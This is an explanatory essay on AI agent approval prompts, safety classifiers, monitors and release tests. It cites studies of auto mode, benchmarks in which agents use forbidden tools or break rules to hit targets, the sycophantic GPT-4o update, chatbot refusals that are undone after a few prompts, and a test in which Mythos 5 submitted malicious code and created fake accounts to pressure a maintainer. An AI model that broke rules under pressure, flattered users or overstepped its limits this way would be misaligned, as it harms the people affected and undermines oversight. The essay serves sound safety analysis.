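Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then checked the same commands with auto mode. The table shows the results. The values 137, 110 and 910 are calculated from the published figures.

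| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. If the testers had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, and made the same decisions, the total stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

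The company that sells auto mode paid for this study. The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. The comparison doesn't count false blocks, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

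Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' low score. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe.

The testers' figures can illustrate this. Suppose a tool that asks about everything gets the 5% rate. Another tool asks only occasionally, so its reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous actions they see. The second tool is safer if it asks about more than this share of dangerous actions:

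5 ÷ 17 ≈ 29%

Even a fairly poor filter could therefore improve on asking about everything.

#### When people do better

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time.

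The two percentages are not directly comparable. This study used only 18 plain-language prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, and most of the unwanted actions were much less harmful than a dangerous shell command. Still, the result suggests that people are better at reviewing a few clear requests than a long series of technical ones.

For another 44 participants, a model approved some of the routine actions and referred the rest to the participant, along with all seven unwanted actions. Participants approved 46% of the unwanted actions. A filter that flags every unwanted action can therefore still fail if it leaves the decision to the user. Auto mode's classifier avoids this by blocking actions itself, though a person is brought in after repeated blocks.

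Letting users write their own rules worked less well. The remaining 35 participants could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Yan assigned some of this group later, without randomisation, but the result gives little reason to think better settings would be enough.

### Why fewer false blocks can improve safety

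In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of the tool, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

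When used alone, the classifier's quick first stage misses 6.6% of dangerous actions, fewer than the full system, but it wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full system would stop 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 of them and wrongly block 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless actions. The table compares these results with those of the first stage alone.

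| | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | About 8 | About 40 | About 1 in 6 |
| First stage alone | About 9 | About 850 | About 1 in 92 |

The first stage alone stops about one more dangerous action but also blocks about 810 more safe ones. If each false block wastes 30 seconds, the total time lost rises from 20 minutes to about seven hours.

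People would probably respond by turning the check off. Suppose that the extra false blocks led users to do 12% of their work in bypass mode, and that dangerous actions were spread evenly across all the work. The first stage would then check only 88% of the actions, and the number of dangerous ones it stopped would fall to:

0.88 × 9.3 ≈ 8.2

This is slightly fewer than the full system would stop if everyone kept it on. A less sensitive check can therefore prevent more harm if it gives people less reason to bypass it.

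### Other evaluations and critics

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This difference may not be due to auto mode, because users chose the mode themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches to checking each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions have more opportunities for serious harm. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random for similar tasks.

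Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the models in bypass mode, so this result is mainly evidence about the models rather than the classifier.

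#### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic did not commission, found much higher miss rates on difficult cases. It tested Claude Code on 128 requests that left the target, extent or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions its classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

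Ji and colleagues note that their requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested an early version of auto mode, in or before April 2026. Their figures are a poor estimate of how often it fails in everyday work, but they do support giving an agent precise instructions.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares auto mode with the researchers' own check. Auto mode's classifier judges a command before it runs, but the same command can have different effects in different projects. The researchers' check first runs the command in an isolated container, records what changes, and lets a model decide whether to keep the result. Because it observes the command's actual effects, it is more like a gas sensor than the step-tracking computer at Sterigenics.

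Replacing the auto mode classifier with the researchers' check reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on a set of 682 tasks. On 102 tasks where the command itself looked harmless, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. With no approval step, the rates were 19.7% and 71.6%, though that test used different software to run the agent.

Wu and colleagues have an interest in the success of their method. They also used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design but not the product Anthropic sells. Their method can undo changes inside the container but can't recall data that has already left it, so they cut off the container's network access.

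#### Limiting what the agent can reach

The software blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

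HSE prefers fixed guards for the same reason. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, even if the classifier fails to block the command. But some jobs need that access, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible if the reviewer sees a few prompts and understands them, but much less so if the dangerous command comes after 50 routine ones.

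### Do agents break rules under pressure?

When an agent does the work, it takes the place of the machine operator. Its training and instructions direct it towards completing the task, although it earns no bonus and doesn't get tired. Researchers have therefore tested whether agents break explicit rules when a deadline or target makes breaking them the easiest way to finish.

#### PropensityBench

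*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and scarce resources, to create 5,874 simulated tasks. The agent was told that either of two tools could complete the task, but its instructions forbade one and explained the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. As long as the agent avoided the forbidden tool, it received increasingly urgent messages, up to a maximum of 12. A single use of the forbidden tool counted as a violation.

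By the highest level of pressure, the models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of tasks on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. Before any pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used it in only about 2% of tasks, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used it in 57.8%. When the researchers asked about the forbidden tools, the models identified them as unsafe more than 99% of the time, so failure to recognise the danger doesn't explain the violations.

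Pressure may not account for the whole increase, because each new message also gave the agent another chance to break the rule. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a violation at every stage, regardless of pressure. Over the 13 stages, including the one before any messages, its chance of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

The researchers found that many violations came soon after the pressure began, which suggests the messages had some effect. A comparison with 12 neutral messages would show how large that effect was.

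#### Performance targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 newer models on 40 scenarios with performance targets. In one scenario, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify, so the agent has to miss the target to follow the rules.

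A panel of AI models judged whether each agent had intentionally broken a rule. The violation rate ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of 25% or more. Newer models had lower rates than their predecessors in five model families and higher rates in four.

Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach a target and one that only made the target seem important. The order raised the violation rate for eight models and lowered it for three, while Opus 4.7 had no violations in either. Both versions included a target, so comparing them can't show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one.

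Li and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate how often agents break rules in real use. The scenarios deliberately put the target and the rules in conflict, a conflict that may be rare in ordinary work. Opus 4.7 failed in none of the 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate on such scenarios could still be as high as about 9%.

In both benchmarks the agent could not finish the job within the rules, much as the operators at Bayer could not reach the required temperature with their heater. A company can reduce this pressure by giving its agents an accepted way to stop and report that a target is out of reach. It should also enforce important rules outside the agent, for example by withholding access to patient records that the agent doesn't need to change, because a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions, like the respirator rule at Illiopolis, works only if it is followed.

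## Safety filters, monitors and release tests at AI companies

Approval prompts slow down the person who uses an AI agent, while filters, monitors and release tests mostly burden the company that runs the system. That company also decides how strict they are. Companies have weakened or overridden some of these safeguards, and have often explained why. There is much less evidence that they did it to save money or beat a competitor.

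### What the safeguards cost

A safety filter blocks harmful inputs to a model or harmful outputs from it. Anthropic's filter targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. For a service that handles a million ordinary conversations and spends $100,000 on computing each day, the filter would refuse 3,800 more conversations and add $23,700 to the daily bill.

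A monitor is a person or program that watches what an AI system does. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and, if the monitor can stop the system, interrupts the work. Release tests delay a launch even when the model passes. The company faces these burdens constantly, while the harm that a safeguard prevents is rare and often falls on people outside the company.

### Uber's test car, 2018

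Developers of self-driving cars faced false alarms before chatbot companies did. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber had set up the brakes.

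The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically. Uber's design switched this system off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

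Uber had also delayed its own software's emergency braking, saying it was concerned about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually.

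In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit her at about 35 mph without the delay, and at about 23 mph without the delay and with the faster build-up that Uber adopted later.

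The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. But Uber's design relied on her in an emergency, and she was alone because Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's job. The staffing cut is the best evidence of production pressure in the case. The documented reasons for switching off the factory brakes and delaying the software's braking were technical.

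Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later. By then, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which braking command took priority, so the factory system could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when this would only make a collision less severe. Each car carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

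Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, although it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. It had previously tested on public roads before engineers solved a real but solvable conflict between the two braking systems.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update, 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed review.

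OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

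The user trial was a poor check for this fault, because people often like a model that tells them what they want to hear. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could have the same bias as the training, much as the supervisor at Sterigenics shared the technicians' mistake. The expert testers' judgments did not depend on user approval, which was a good reason to give their doubts more weight.

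OpenAI followed its own launch rules and still made a bad decision, as happened with the *Challenger* waivers. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. The company's account mentions no deadline or competitor. Popularity with users is commercially valuable, so OpenAI may have launched for commercial reasons, but that is an inference.

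Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the user figures look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

This change will cause some false trips, because testers' hunches are sometimes wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Holding each one for a week over such doubts would have added five weeks in total, which seems a small delay for catching a release like this one. The account does not specify who can lift a block, which will matter when a popular update is waiting.

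### Shorter tests and competitors' safeguards

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it thoroughly tested models for catastrophic risks.

Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, but they mostly check for problems someone has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. To judge whether shorter testing is adequate, a company could keep testing after launch and publish how many serious problems it found only then.

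Some companies' safety policies now take competitors into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to allow itself to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

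In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge not to train models without adequate safeguards. Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. A public announcement helps by leaving a record, as a bypass permit does, but the companies still decide for themselves.

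### Cheaper filters

A company has less reason to weaken a filter or leave it off if the filter costs less to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that the costs of Anthropic's 2025 filter had made it less practical to deploy. They redesigned it to examine most conversations with a check that takes very little compute and to use the more expensive check only on suspicious ones.

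An intermediate version shows how this saves money. A small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a classifier that cost three times as much to run. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is:

1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

This takes less than half the computation of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of what remains, so the researchers replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces. The probe adds almost no computation. As in auto mode, a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a closer look.

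Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the filter's extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%, which is roughly a 24-fold saving. The paper's 40-fold saving is relative to an intermediate version that used about 50% more computing than the older design. In the imaginary service with a $100,000 daily bill, the filter's cost would fall from $23,700 a day to about $1,000.

False refusals also seem to have fallen, though the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant. The newer figure, 0.05%, is the share of real traffic that the filter flagged during a month-long trial in the background. Some of those conversations may have been harmful, so the filter wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, the imaginary service would turn away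 no more than 500 harmless conversations a day.

Anthropic's newer, cheaper filter shows no sign of being weaker than the older one, but test counts alone are not strong evidence that it is better. People whom Anthropic invited to break the filters found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in 198,000 against the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average. If attempts succeed independently, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate.

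### Vetted access

Some people have a legitimate need for what a filter blocks. A security engineer looking for flaws in an employer's software may ask the same questions as a criminal, so a filter that checks only the questions will treat both alike. Companies can give approved organisations access that the public does not have.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company gave it to selected technology firms and infrastructure providers to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic also limited a later model, Mythos 5, to selected partners, but released Fable 5 more widely with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

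Vetted access works as an authorised bypass. It gives people with legitimate work an approved route, so they don't need to disguise their requests. But approving an organisation once is not enough, and the access should come with the same conditions as a plant's bypass permit. Vetting checks only the user, but a model can do harm that its user never intended.

### Removing the hazard

Vetted access and filters are hard to maintain on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out that once the files are released, the developer has less power to restrict access, watch for misuse or update the safeguards. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger in the model itself by limiting the hacking ability of its new Kimi model.

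Moonshot noticed that its models got better at exploiting software flaws with more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, where the model learns by attempting problems. Moonshot removed both from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept ordinary coding tasks. It said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

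The company's hacking test asked models to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor, K3, 33.3%. Removing the material therefore cancelled only part of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

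The model still gained five-sixths of the extra ability, probably because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Bayer similarly reduced a hazard without eliminating it when it greatly cut its stock of methyl isocyanate. According to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so attackers already had an open model at least as capable as K3.1 Pro.

A clear advantage of the reduction over a filter is that nobody can undo it by switching off a check. Someone with enough data and computing power could restore the skills through further training, but that takes more effort than deleting a filter. The drawback is that defenders lose the skills too, even if they have been vetted.

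### Gaps in coverage

A filter protects only the products and settings where it runs. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots answered voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate for Anthropic's Claude was about one in three. Claude once gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

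Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because part of the study used the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. If so, people who use Claude through another company's product may lack those safeguards without knowing it. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. If that is correct, missing safeguards do not explain the errors, and the website's safeguards did little to prevent them. Anthropic could resolve the disagreement by listing which safeguards run on each interface.

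A refusal can also be easy to undo. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all declined at first. After two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates who matched the user's views. Adding that the user was "in a hurry" was enough for most of them.

Monitoring can have gaps too. After Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, an independent AI evaluator, wrote that examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

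### Why test with the safeguards off?

In the UK test in July 2026, the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards used on its general-release models were off, and that the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

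It would be a mistake to conclude that evaluators should always leave safeguards on. They need to know what a model can and will do if a filter fails, and an active filter can hide this. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 20% of runs and a filter stops 95% of those attempts. With the filter on, only 1% of runs show a dangerous action, and the chance of seeing none in 43 runs is:

0.99⁴³ ≈ 65%

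With the filter off, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is less than 1 in 10,000. Evaluators who tested only the filtered model would probably conclude that it behaves well, and would learn otherwise only when somebody got past the filter. Plants bypass interlocks for a similar reason when they test a sensor.

During such a test, an AI model needs substitute protection, such as an isolated environment and someone able to stop the run. That protection was weak in AISI's July test because the model could reach the internet. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It has strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Evaluators should also test the complete system with its safeguards on, since that is what customers will use.

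### Where the comparison with machinery fails

Unlike a door switch, which detects whether a door is shut, a safety filter estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold the company has chosen. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filters would refuse 0.1% of a collection of conversations. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it means that the acceptable refusal rate determined how strict the filters were.

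A company under pressure could lower the filter's false-positive rate to 0.05% by moving the threshold, but the filter would then miss more harmful conversations. The filter would still be on, so an auditor would find nothing comparable to a spare key for a machine's interlock. Moving the threshold may be the right decision if a stricter filter would drive people to unfiltered products. To judge the change, an auditor needs the false-positive rate and the miss rate from before and after it.

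People trying to get past a filter may want the harm it prevents, whereas a machinist who bypasses a guard only wants to finish a part. Making the filter more convenient will not satisfy someone who wants help with a chemical weapon. Such a person can keep trying and share any method that works, so a miss rate measured on past attempts may not hold for new ones. ISO's advice to first reduce the motivation for bypassing still makes sense for honest users and for the company, since a less burdensome filter gives both less reason to bypass it, but the filter also has to be hard for attackers to beat.

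Inspectors can examine the interlock switch on a lathe, but an AI company's safety filter runs on the company's own servers. The company can change the filter's threshold or leave the filter out of one product, and outsiders may not notice. European law will soon require machines to log changes to their safety software, and AI companies could keep a similar log of each filter's threshold, the products it covers and who approved each change. Because the company would keep this log itself, auditors should check it by sending unannounced test requests through every interface that customers use.
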